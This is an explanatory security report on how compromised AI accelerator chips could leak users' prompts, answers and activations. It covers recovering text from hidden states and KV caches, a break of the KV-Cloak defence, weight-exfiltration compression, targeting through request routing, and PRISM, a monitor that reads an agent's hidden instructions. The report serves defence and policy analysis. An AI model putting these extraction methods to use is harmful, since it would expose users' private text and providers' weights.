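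Office work shows the same pattern. Arya and colleagues studied 121 million model calls from four of Microsoft's workplace AI services. In the service that does long research tasks, the median prompt grew from about 9,800 tokens on the first call to 68,000 by the thirtieth. In all four services, input made up at least 98% of the tokens, so a spy who could read only the answers would miss most of the text. According to *CacheWise* (2026), the ratio of input to output is about 21 times higher for coding agents than for chatbots.

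Long contexts also make the activations very large. Arya and colleagues estimated that the KV cache of a median research session fills 25.7 GiB, at 320 KiB per token. Leaking this cache at 1 kbit/s would take seven years, compared with 24 minutes for the text it was computed from.

### Could a trojan compress the text?

Uncompressed text takes seventeen bits per token. Text compresses well because much of it is predictable, and language models are very good at predicting it. The model estimates a probability for every possible next token, and arithmetic coding then uses fewer bits for likely tokens. A token with probability p takes about −log2(p) bits, so a token with a 50% chance takes one bit and a token with a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about ten. The receiver runs the same model and uses its predictions to decode the tokens one by one.

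UW SyFI Lab's *Meet LLMc* (2025) describes a simpler version, which stores each token's rank in the model's list of predictions. The actual token is usually near the top of the list, so most ranks are small numbers that take few bits to store.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, to compress real chatbot conversations. The compressed text was 18% of the original size, or 9% when they first adapted the model to the topic. Gzip, an ordinary compression program, only reached 77%. For 17-bit tokens, these ratios correspond to about 3, 1.5 and 13 bits per token, respectively. At 3 bits per token, the 1 kbit/s channel could capture a third of the example server's text instead of 6%.

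A trojan small enough to hide could hardly run such a compressor. Mistral 7B takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and has to process every token it compresses, which would take memory and computing time away from the chip's normal work. The language-model trojan that Amgain and colleagues built added only six flip-flops. Gzip is far less demanding, but it searches up to 32 kilobytes of recent text for repeated passages, so it would still need much more memory than six flip-flops hold. It would save less than a quarter of the bandwidth.

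Decoding would also be fragile. Rinberg and colleagues warn that the sender's and receiver's models must compute exactly the same probabilities, because a small mismatch can corrupt everything decoded after it. Different hardware, or different requests in the same batch, can cause such a mismatch.

A spy might settle for the gist. When Rinberg and colleagues asked a model to rewrite its own solutions to mathematics and programming problems as briefly as possible, the compressed result was 3% to 4% of the original size. But writing the short version took a capable model, which a trojan would have even more trouble running.

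Thieves can compress weights too. Brown and Mazeika found in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that weights could shrink by up to 16 times with little harm to the model if the thief cares only about getting them out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. If the same ratio held for Llama 3.1 70B, the 36 years would fall to a little over two, and the weights would be as big as 4 million uncompressed prompts instead of 66 million. The gap would still be huge, and a small trojan probably couldn't do this compression either.

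### Could a spy recompute the answer?

An answer adds very little information if the spy already has the prompt and the model's weights. The randomness in the model's choice of tokens comes from a generator that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, the spy can run the model and get the answer without stealing it. A seed is typically 32 or 64 bits long, while a 400-token answer takes 6,800 bits.

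In practice, the copy would be imperfect. Karvonen and colleagues recomputed models' answers in this way to check whether providers were running the models they advertised, and more than 98% of the tokens matched. But they had the real answers, so they could continue from the right token after each mismatch, which a spy couldn't do. If 2% of tokens differed, the first error would come after about 50 tokens on average, and the rest of the answer could then be different.

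Karvonen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with the random choice switched off, produced 80 different answers. The load on the server can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. If the spy reran a prompt, the answer would probably be similar in content to the original, but the spy couldn't rely on its exact wording.

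Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, but the weights of most leading commercial models are secret, so a spy would have to steal those first. A spy who has only the prompts may still get many of the answers, because each new prompt in a conversation normally includes the earlier turns.

### How does a data centre's text compare with its models?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published its traffic for one day in early 2025. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports 608 billion input tokens, 56% of them from the cache, and 168 billion output tokens. At 17 bits per token, the prompts come to 1.3 terabytes and the answers to 357 gigabytes, two and a half times the size of Llama 3.1 70B.

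*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post on the work of Rinberg and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day, about the size of a leading model's weights. The text estimate assumes that OpenAI produces four times OpenRouter's volume of about 1 trillion tokens a day. The post uses these figures to discuss limits on outgoing traffic.

A trillion tokens at two bytes each make 2 terabytes, not the 500 gigabytes given in the post. The post's estimate also assumes that half of the tokens are output, but OpenRouter's average lengths imply only about 6%. The two errors largely cancel out, and correcting both gives about half a terabyte a day.

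In a comment below the post, a reader estimates that each data centre produces 1 to 10 terabytes of output per day, and that the weights of a leading model fall in the same size range. The reader starts from Google's total traffic in July 2025, assumes that a tenth of it is output and that ten data centres share the load, and projects 16-fold growth over eight months. This projection was too steep. Thompson (2026), who tracks the industry's token counts on his website, lists Google at 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, roughly three times the July 2025 figure. With the reader's other assumptions, this is about 2 terabytes of answers per data centre per day, still within the estimated range.

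These estimates cover only answers, because answers have to leave the data centre. A trojan inside a chip could capture prompts as well. If a tenth of the tokens are output, there are nine input tokens for every output token, and the total would be about 20 terabytes per data centre per day, though much of it would be repeated context.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that outside developers' use of Google's models reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up 40% in three months. At 17 bits per token, about two minutes of this traffic would contain as many bits as the weights of Llama 3.1 70B.

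### When does stealing text need far less bandwidth than stealing weights?

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that weights might be much easier to secure than emails or source code because they are so big. Prompts and answers don't have this protection. Even one bit per second is useful to a spy who wants only selected text, because it would leak five 1,000-token prompts a day. At the same rate, leaking the weights of Llama 3.1 70B would take about 36,000 years. The trojan would still need a way to recognise which prompts to leak.

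The advantage disappears if the spy wants all the text. On the server handling 1,000 tokens a second, the text adds up to the size of Llama 3.1 70B's weights in about two years. On one of LMSYS's prefill servers, that would take 15 days. By the estimates above, a day's text from a whole data centre is at least as large as a leading model, so taking all of it would need enough bandwidth to steal the model every day.

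Activations lose their size advantage over the weights even faster. On the server that processes 1,000 tokens per second, one layer's hidden states outgrow the weights in less than two and a half hours. Across all layers, the hidden states for a single coding-agent request with 119,000 tokens of context would fill 156 gigabytes, more than the model itself. In a day at 1 kbit/s, a trojan could send either 5 million token numbers or one layer's hidden states for about 660 tokens, roughly a page of text.

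## Can text be recovered from stolen activations?

A trojan in the middle of a pipeline, or in the memory that stores the KV cache, may be able to steal only activations, which the attacker would then have to turn back into text. Researchers have shown that an attacker who has the model's weights can recover the text exactly, but this is much harder without the weights.

### Do different prompts always give different hidden states?

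A model might lose part of the text while processing it. Each layer mixes a token's vector with the vectors of earlier tokens and rescales the result, and many of these operations can turn different inputs into the same output. If two prompts produced the same hidden state, a thief who had that state could not tell which one the user had typed.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Write r(s; θ) for the hidden state that a model with weights θ computes at the last token of a prompt s, after its final layer. According to the theorem, with probability one,

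s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length.

The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the standard design for chatbots, in which a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The model's internal functions must be real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness in which a power series describes the function around every point. The weights must start as random draws from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and training must consist of a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps. "With probability one" refers to the random starting weights.

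The proof takes two different prompts and measures the squared distance between their hidden states. This distance is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve on paper has no area. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights make the last token attend almost entirely to the place where the prompts differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where the two prompts' hidden states are identical. Training doesn't move them into that set either, because a gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights but can't flatten a region with volume into a set without any.

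The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 70B takes 131,072 bits, so it can have at most 2^131,072 values. Beyond about 7,700 tokens, there are more possible prompts than values, so some very long prompts must share a final hidden state, though nearly all of these would be gibberish. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), a follow-up to the theorem, notes that the proof also doesn't cover training in low precision or with clipped updates. Two tokens also become impossible to tell apart if someone deliberately gives them the same starting vector.

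Experiments suggest that rounding rarely gives two different prompts the same activations. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and found no collisions among the resulting 343 billion-plus pairs per model. Rounding the weights to 4 bits caused no collisions either. When von Strauss rounded the activations to 4 bits instead, a small number of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers, but none did at 8 bits.

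### Guessing a prompt one token at a time

The theorem shows that the activations still contain the text, but a thief also needs a practical way to recover it. Trying every possible prompt would take far too long. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, avoids this by using the fact that each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point.

Suppose a model's whole vocabulary is "buy", "sell" and "gold", and a user types "sell gold". The thief has stolen the hidden states at both positions from one layer. The first state depends only on the first word, so the thief runs a copy of the model on each word in the vocabulary and compares the results with the first stolen state. If that state is (0.3, 0.8), and "buy" gives (0.9, 0.1), "sell" gives (0.3, 0.8) and "gold" gives (−0.5, 0.4), then the first word is "sell". The thief then runs "sell buy", "sell sell" and "sell gold", and finds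 that the result for "sell gold" matches the second stolen state.

This takes at most six trials. In general, recovering a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens takes at most T × V trials, while the number of possible prompts is V^T. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials, compared with about 10^94 possible prompts.

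SIPIT usually needs far fewer guesses, because it uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try next. A gradient shows how to change the input to bring the computed state closer to the stolen one. On GPT-2 Small, the algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each on one data-centre GPU. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the recovery didn't depend on the text making sense. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour per prompt.

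Nikolaou and colleagues used shorter prompts with larger models. They exactly recovered 50 prompts, each 10 tokens long, from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights. Each prompt took about 549 seconds, or 55 seconds per token, and they tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. If the time grew in proportion to length, a 1,000-token prompt would take about 15 hours, and the average prompt on OpenRouter, at 6,000 tokens, would take almost four days. A spy with a rack of GPUs could do this for a few chosen documents but not for everything that passes through a busy server.

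SIPIT tolerates small errors in the stolen states, which can arise when a thief's computer rounds numbers differently from the victim's. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the hidden states that any two candidate tokens would produce after the same preceding text. If the error is less than Δ/2, SIPIT still finds the right token because the true token's state remains the closest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts in the large test was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. However, von Strauss found that the numbers in the states also get larger with depth, and that the gaps stay roughly constant relative to their size, so deeper layers may be no easier to attack.

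Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2. They adjusted a vector that didn't have to match any real token until it reproduced the stolen state, and only then looked for the nearest tokens. This recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. Doubling the number of steps and testing up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%. SIPIT recovered every one of the same prompts exactly and was at least 27 times as fast.

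Most of the slower method's mistakes were in common function words, and it recovered the words that carried the content almost perfectly. The thief can also tell which recovered texts are correct without knowing the originals, by running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing the resulting states with the stolen ones. The states match almost exactly if every token is right, but if one is wrong, the mismatch is about ten billion times larger by the end of the prompt.

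### Recovering long prompts from the middle of a model

Real prompts are much longer than 20 tokens. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) attacked long prompts by reconstructing all the tokens together. Their method starts with blank input vectors, runs them through the first layers of the model, and compares the resulting hidden states with the stolen ones. It then adjusts the inputs to reduce the difference, and repeats the process 50,000 times by default. Finally, it replaces each input vector with the most similar token.

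In deep layers, the adjustments became so large that the search failed. Dong and colleagues fixed this by building each input vector from about 4,000 basic vectors instead of choosing among more than 120,000 tokens. In their best-known result, they recovered a medical consultation prompt of 4,112 tokens from layer 16 of the 32 in Llama 3 8B, with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100. The F1 score combines the share of recovered tokens that were right with the share of original tokens that were found. Similarity in meaning, measured separately, was 95 out of 100.

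A chip in the middle of a pipeline would process layer 16, so this is the closest published experiment to a trojan in that position. The attack didn't recover any of the long test prompts perfectly. The errors would hardly matter to an attacker reading about a patient's symptoms, but they could make a stolen password unusable.

This attack was less accurate on deeper layers. In Llama 2 7B, the best version exactly recovered 53% of prompts of up to 63 tokens from layer 2, 32% from layer 16 and 4% from the last layer. SIPIT, by contrast, took only slightly longer on deeper layers of GPT-2. Depth probably affects SIPIT less because it only has to confirm one token at a time by running the model forwards, while Dong and colleagues' attack has to adjust thousands of tokens at once through many layers.

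### Three attacks on the KV cache

A thief with access to memory is more likely to find the KV cache than hidden states, because serving software keeps the cache for later use and discards most hidden states almost immediately. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of recovering text from the cache.

A layer computes a token's value vector v by multiplying its current vector x by a fixed matrix W. Their inversion attack reverses this multiplication. If W is square and has an inverse, the thief can compute x = vW⁻¹. In the first layer, x identifies the token, and the attack recovered the text of Llama 7B's prompts almost perfectly. In deeper layers, x already contains information from other tokens, and the attack produced noise. In most newer models, W isn't square because groups of attention heads share their keys and values. The attack failed on one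 such model, Llama 3.1 8B, even in the first layer.

This gives newer models little protection, because in the first layer a token's value vector depends only on the token itself. In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) computed the value vector of every token in the vocabulary, then identified tokens by looking up their vectors in that list. Anyone with the model's weights can do the same with stolen vectors. The part of the vector from a single attention head was enough to identify the tokens, so splitting the cache between chips by head wouldn't prevent the attack.

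The collision attack works in any layer and resembles SIPIT. The attacker computes the keys and values that each candidate token would produce and looks for one that is unusually close to the stolen entry. Luo and colleagues tested candidates in order of the probability the model assigned them, since the next token in a real prompt is usually among the most probable. On Llama 3.2 1B, searching only the most probable eighth of the vocabulary kept 96% of the accuracy and cut the average time for one layer's cache from about five seconds to two. An improved version used measurements from the attacker's own prompts to decide how close a match had to be. With the right weights, its reconstructions from the first, middle or last layer were nearly perfect in all five models tested.

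In the injection attack, the thief loads the stolen cache into a copy of the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content." The model then continues the victim's conversation and repeats some of it. The output averaged 0.58 on a similarity scale where identical text scores 1 and unrelated text usually scores below 0.1. The attack takes only one run of the model, but it needs the cache from every layer, which a trojan in one chip of a pipeline would never have.

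### Can the provider disguise its activations?

Luo and colleagues proposed a defence called KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache before storing it. Serving software divides the cache into blocks, often of 16 tokens, and each block is a matrix K with one row per token. KV-Cloak stores

K′ = S P (K + A) M

instead. M and S are secret matrices that mix the columns and the rows. P shuffles the rows in a new random order for each block, and A adds large marker values from which the legitimate system can work out the order. A block of 16 rows has about 21 trillion possible orders, and Luo and colleagues relied on this number to keep attackers from working out the secrets. All three attacks then produced nothing better than random text. The defence cost less than 0.5% of the time needed to process the prompt, whereas ordinary encryption took almost as long as processing the prompt itself.

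In November 2026, Yi and colleagues broke it. An attacker submits a prompt that repeats one token many times. Every row of a block is then identical, so shuffling changes only the position of the marker, and the 21 trillion possible orders produce only 16 different results. Subtracting one result from another cancels the text and leaves only the effect of the marker, from which the attacker can calculate the secret matrices. A prompt of 2,048 tokens was enough in all 100 trials.

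With those secrets, Yi and colleagues recovered every token in the complete cache blocks of 3,000 real chatbot prompts, across eleven models. They did not recover the order of the tokens within each block. A language model used to reorder them put only 28.6% of tokens in the right position and reconstructed one prompt out of 602 perfectly. But an attacker often doesn't need the order. Given the rest of the message and a list of 100 possible passwords, card numbers or similar details, the attack picked the right one 97.5% of the time.

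KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the flaw. The attacker needs access to the stored cache and must run their own prompt through the system while it is using the same secrets as for the victim's prompt. After the secrets changed, the old calculations recovered only 0.4% of tokens. Yi and colleagues recommend properly encrypting the cache instead of scrambling it, although encryption was considerably slower in their tests.

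Even if KV-Cloak's scrambling were unbroken, it would not stop a trojan in the accelerator, because the GPU has to undo the scrambling before it can use the cache. Luo and colleagues assumed that the attacker can't see the values the GPU is working on.

Adding random noise can also hide the text, but enough noise to do so usually ruins the model's answers. In Luo and colleagues' tests, a very weak setting lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test from 67% to 28%, and the same setting left the collision attack largely effective on the models where they tried it. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 noise settings on single hidden states and found none that gave both moderate privacy and moderately useful output. His attacker only had to pick the right prompt from a long list, which is easier than a real spy's task, but he also trained a system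 to write out the text. It recovered 94% of short GPT-2 passages exactly from noise-free states. One type of noise reduced this to zero but made the model much less useful. Bell proposes instead redesigning the model so that the part that determines its output contains less of the text, though he found that this makes the model somewhat worse at predicting text.

### What if the thief has only part of the activations?

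SIPIT needs the hidden states at every position in the prompt from one layer, although Bell describes it as needing only one state. By the theorem, the state at the last position identifies the whole prompt, so the prompt could in principle be recovered from that state alone. Nikolaou and colleagues give no efficient method for this and leave it to future work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the model's next-token probabilities, so a full set of them would in principle also identify the prompt, subject to the same caveat about rounding.

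Trained systems have made some progress on recovering text from a single state. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) cites a 2023 method, vec2text, that recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from one vector each. Those vectors came from embedding models, which are built to summarise a text's meaning for search. The result may not carry over to a chatbot's hidden states, because they are built to predict the next word.

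Alhalawani and colleagues adapted this approach to reconstruct the simple prompts in their Raspberry Pi experiment. They ran 2.68 million other prompts through the model and trained a second model to write out each prompt from the last hidden state the first model produced. They aimed only to recover the prompts' meaning. Nobody seems to have recovered the exact text of a long document from one hidden state of a chatbot.

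A trojan might capture only the activations that the model computes while it writes its answer, and none from when it reads the prompt. This could happen where separate groups of chips handle prefill and decode. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a system to list a model's instructions using only the activations from the last 128 tokens of its answer. They built it so that a supervisor can check whether an AI agent is following hidden or malicious instructions. For example, if a model were asked to write a polite email to a boss without mentioning a surprise party, the ideal output would list each of those conditions separately.

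PRISM scored an average of 0.754, compared with 0.532 for the best earlier method. The score rises with the share of instructions found and falls with each invented one, so 0.754 doesn't mean that PRISM recovered 75.4% of the prompt. The score also measures matches in meaning rather than wording. A spy could learn from the recovered instructions what a user wanted and what they were trying to conceal, but would not get the text of an attached contract.

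The model's answer may reveal almost as much about the prompt as stolen activations do. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to work backwards from a reply to a prompt that could have produced it, without using any activations. In a comparison by Dong and colleagues on short prompts, an earlier method that read only the output text recovered about as many correct tokens as their own attack on layer 24 of 32. A trojan that can get the answer's token IDs would therefore gain little by also stealing late-layer activations.

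### Does keeping the weights secret protect users?

The main objection is that every exact method requires the model's weights, which the companies behind many of the leading chatbots keep secret. A spy with stolen activations from such a model can't run candidate tokens through a copy of it. Luo and colleagues tested how much the collision attack depends on having the right weights by giving it different ones. The table shows how similar the recovered text was to the original, where 1 means identical.

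| Weights the attacker has | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The public model from which the target was fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| A separately trained model of similar design | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A separately trained model was useless for recovering the text, even though it came from the same company and had the same number of weights. So a spy can't use just any available model to recover text from a secret model's activations.

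Secrecy does not protect open-weight models, which many people use. DeepSeek, for example, publishes the weights of its main models. Many companies also fine-tune a public model on their own data because training one from scratch is very expensive. Dong and colleagues showed how an attacker could identify the public model from the activations and use it as a substitute for the fine-tuned one. The table suggests that this works well for the first layer and less well in the middle layers, where a trojan is most likely to have only activations. The simpler version of the collision attack did better there, at 0.49, but that is still far from recovering the exact text.

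A spy without any related model could instead train an inverter, a system that learns from paired examples to translate activations into text. Dong and colleagues' inverter reached an F1 score of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens without using the target model's weights, so keeping the weights secret is not a complete defence.

A trained inverter needs example activations from the target model itself, on text similar to what the victims write. A spy could send in prompts as an ordinary customer and have the trojan return the activations, but a slow trojan couldn't return enough of them. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B, one layer's hidden states for a thousand prompts of 1,000 tokens would take about four years to send at 1 kbit/s. Someone who works for the provider or an auditor could collect the examples much faster. Trained inverters are therefore a more realistic threat from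 insiders than from slow trojans.

The spy could also steal the weights by another route, such as hacking the provider. One theft would be enough to decode all activations from that version of the model, including any collected earlier. The stolen weights might also partly work for decoding activations from the next version, if the provider had only fine-tuned the old one.

A trojan in the middle of a pipeline is a poor way to read prompts sent to a secret model, unless the spy already has the weights. If the model is public, the spy could recover the exact text, limited mainly by how many activations the trojan can send.

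### Should the law treat activations as text?

Nikolaou and colleagues argue from their theorem that a company that stores or transmits hidden states, which they call "the prompt in disguise", is handling the user's exact words. They conclude that data-protection law should impose the same duties for hidden states as for the prompt itself. If a user asks a provider to delete a conversation, for example, deleting the text but keeping the KV cache would not be enough.

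They contrast this with a 2024 paper from Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, which argued that a language model's weights are not personal data because training turns texts into abstract mathematical representations. That argument is about what a model retains from millions of training documents, whereas a hidden state comes from one user's prompt. Anyone with the weights and the hidden states at every position in the prompt can recover it.

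The argument is strongest for the provider, which has the weights and could run the recovery at any time. It is weaker for an outside company that stores cached activations from a model whose weights it can't access. The test in European law is whether someone could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use, and a storage company could argue that breaking into an AI laboratory to get the weights isn't one of them. It couldn't argue this for an open-weight model, because it could download the weights.

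## Could a compromised chip pick out the conversations a spy wants?

A trojan that sends data out of the chip slowly can't send most of the text. In the earlier example of a 1 kbit/s leak from a server handling 1,000 tokens a second, it could send about 6%. A spy who wants the conversations of one company or one person therefore needs the trojan to select the right text, but it has little information for doing so. The accelerator normally receives numbers without account names. The provider spreads requests over many machines, most of which may not contain the trojan. The attacker also had to finish the trojan before anyone had trained the model it would spy on.

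### What can still identify a user?

The text of a conversation can often identify the people involved. A contract names the parties, and an email usually includes the names of its sender and recipient. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that this is true even of a service Apple built to hide who is asking. The machine that answers a request has access to any identifying details the user put in it.

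A spy can easily find names in stolen text, but a trojan would have to find them before sending anything, by comparing token numbers with a stored list. The same name can split into different tokens depending on capital letters or a preceding space, and the trojan would need a separate list for each model's vocabulary.

The instructions an organisation gives its chatbot are a better marker. In OpenAI's system, a request starts with OpenAI's hidden message, followed by definitions of the tools the model may use, the customer's instructions and the conversation. OpenAI advises customers to keep the opening unchanged so that it can reuse cached keys and values. A bank's assistant might therefore start every conversation with the same long passage, which identifies the bank even if no employee types its name. *CacheRoute* (2026) describes a large service for businesses where each business's standing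 context also recurs across conversations.

Caching can also hide this marker. If the bank's instructions are already in the cache, a trojan that reads only incoming token numbers would get the employee's question without the passage that identifies the bank.

The model running on a chip can sometimes identify the customer. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform. Of the platform's 9,174 models, 5,252 were private models that individual customers had deployed for restricted use. A spy who could recognise one of these on a chip would know whose requests the chip was handling.

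The easiest target is a customer that doesn't share its hardware, such as a bank or government agency that buys servers or rents ones nobody else uses. The attacker chooses the target when the chips are shipped. The trojan then doesn't need to pick out the target's prompts, because every prompt on those servers is the target's.

The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that American authorities secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips. Some of the trackers were inside Dell and Super Micro servers, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). An agency that can hide a tracker in a chosen server could probably hide something else there, although these trackers were not trojans and had nothing to do with users' data.

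A change inside the silicon is harder to aim at a particular customer, because a foundry usually makes chips before anyone has decided who will get them. The attacker would have to swap altered chips into that customer's order later, or put the trojan in every chip and switch it on only in the customer's.

### The odds of meeting a compromised chip

Suppose the target shares hardware with everyone else. If a share p of all chips is compromised, each copy of the model uses k chips, and the provider routes n requests independently, the probability that at least one request meets a compromised chip is

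1 − (1 − p)^(k × n)

If 1% of chips are compromised and each copy of the model runs on 8, the probability that at least one compromised chip processes a given request is 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%. Over 30 requests, the probability rises to 1 − 0.99^240, or about 91%.

The spy still might not get the text. On average, only 2.3 of the 30 requests would reach a compromised chip. If the trojan could leak only 6% of the requests it handled and chose them at random, the chance of stealing at least one of the 30 would fall from 91% to about 13%.

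*DLB* (Balseiro, Wydrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google distributes millions of requests per second over millions of accelerators, so 1% of them would be tens of thousands of chips. If only 1,000 chips out of two million were compromised, the chance that any of the 30 requests reaches a compromised one would be 11%.

A trojan added at the design stage would instead be in every chip of that type. Even then, it might miss much of a provider's traffic. For example, InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic runs its Claude models on three hardware platforms, so a trojan in one would get nothing from the other two.

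Location can improve the attacker's odds. Google's system has to keep some traffic within a region, for example to comply with European rules on personal data. Compromised chips in a European data centre would therefore process European users' requests more often than if requests were spread evenly worldwide.

### What if a user keeps returning to the same machine?

The calculation above assumes that the provider picks a new machine for every request. Providers often prefer to send a conversation back to the machine that already has its KV cache. Google's system sends follow-up requests back to the same place unless another would be faster even without the cache. Balseiro and colleagues found that 60% to 70% of requests could benefit from caching.

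OpenAI chooses a machine partly using a hash, a short number computed from the first tokens of the prompt. Requests from one organisation that start with the same instructions therefore tend to go to the same machine, although some may go elsewhere when there are more than 15 a minute. Nixon and colleagues saw one heavy user's traffic stay mostly on one copy of the model when the platform was quiet and spread over many copies when it was busy.

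If all 30 requests go to one copy, there is a 7.7% chance that all are exposed and a 92.3% chance that none are. The average number exposed is still 2.3. This routing is worse for a spy who needs something from a particular person, but better for one who wants complete conversations from anyone.

If the compromised chips arrive in a single shipment and fill whole servers, a 1% share of chips affects only 1% of model copies, instead of 7.7%.

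| Where the compromised chips are | How the 30 requests travel | Chance that at least one is exposed | Average number exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Independently | 91% | 2.3 |
| Scattered at random | All to one copy | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| Filling 1% of servers | Independently | 26% | 0.3 |
| Filling 1% of servers | All to one copy | 1% | 0.3 |
| Filling the target's reserved servers | Either way | 100% | 30 |

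Compromising every chip in a server helps the attacker because at least one of the trojans will then handle the token numbers.

Spreading a conversation over many machines also protects it less than you would expect from the averages. A machine without the conversation's cache has to process all the earlier turns again, unless the provider copies the cache over. A trojan in a machine that handles only the 25th request might therefore get the token numbers of the whole conversation up to that point.

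A software fault at Anthropic shows how a small share of requests can affect many users. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that sent some requests for the company's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers in August 2025. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at its peak, after Anthropic changed how it balanced load between servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, its coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. No data was stolen, but if those servers had been compromised, they would have received messages from just as many users.

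Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to return there. Without this, someone who sent 30 requests when misrouting was at its peak would have had a 99.5% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. Stickiness probably kept the share of affected users down, though the misrouting rate was also much lower for most of the month. The rate also varied greatly between services, and on Amazon's Bedrock the bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

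### Can a provider prevent targeting?

Apple designed *Private Cloud Compute*, its cloud service for AI requests from iPhones and Macs, to keep attackers who tamper with a few machines in the supply chain from steering a chosen user's requests to those machines.

The user's device leaves personal details out of the information used for routing. It uses a one-time credential that isn't tied to an account to prove that it may use the service, and a relay run by another company hides its internet address. The load balancer then offers a small set of machines without knowing who is asking, and the device encrypts the request so that only those machines can read it. A single compromised machine can therefore decrypt only a small portion of all requests. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the idea as new to machine learning and suggests that it would also reduce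 the harm from leaky hardware.

Dittmar and colleagues examined the software on Apple's devices and found weaknesses in the credentials. The service accepted the same "one-time" credential two to five times. Each credential also contains a value that lets the machine processing the request link requests from the same device. The value doesn't reveal the user's name, but if one request contained the name, a spy could attach it to the others. A trojan confined to the arithmetic circuits would not have access to the credentials, but one elsewhere in the machine might.

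Apple has since extended the service to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes protecting against supply-chain attacks with a permanent record of the hardware there that nobody can alter unnoticed. Such a record could help expose a machine that someone had added or swapped, but it would not reveal a trojan already inside the listed chips.

Random routing protects users only when most machines are clean. If every chip contains the trojan, every request runs on a compromised chip. Apple reasons that such a broad attack would probably be detected, but detection is less certain if the trojan is part of the chip's design, because every copy would look the same.

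### How could a trojan target a model that didn't exist yet?

In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues argued that a trojan aimed at a particular model must be programmable after the chip is in use. Companies design accelerators without knowing exactly which models will run on them, often before those models have been trained.

Their own trojan was designed for sabotage. It replaces a few of a model's weights as the accelerator loads them from memory. The attacker first inserts the trojan, which does nothing until programmed. Once the chip is in use, the attacker gets a copy of the model, works out the smallest set of weights to change, and loads the new values into the trojan. The trojan then replaces those weights whenever the chip runs that model, and leaves other models unchanged.

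The team added this trojan to a commercial accelerator design running on an FPGA and tested it on a model that recognises traffic signs. Replacing 30 weights was enough to make the model read a marked stop sign as a right-of-way sign 78% of the time. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger.

Updating a trojan requires a second break-in, separate from the one in the supply chain. For a car, Warnecke and colleagues suggest that the attacker could make the update during an inspection, through remote access or by infiltrating the company that supplies the model. They also point out that the attacker could put the trojan in every vehicle but load the harmful weights only into selected ones. The attacker could then choose targets long after the chips were made, and different people could carry out the two stages.

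The experiment left out the hidden update mechanism, and the team instead loaded the new weights by reconfiguring the FPGA. A data-centre GPU has fixed circuits, so its trojan would need a built-in way to receive updates. The attacker would also need a way to send them, for example through the provider's software. Warnecke and colleagues expect their design to work on fixed chips such as Google's TPUs, but they haven't tested it there.

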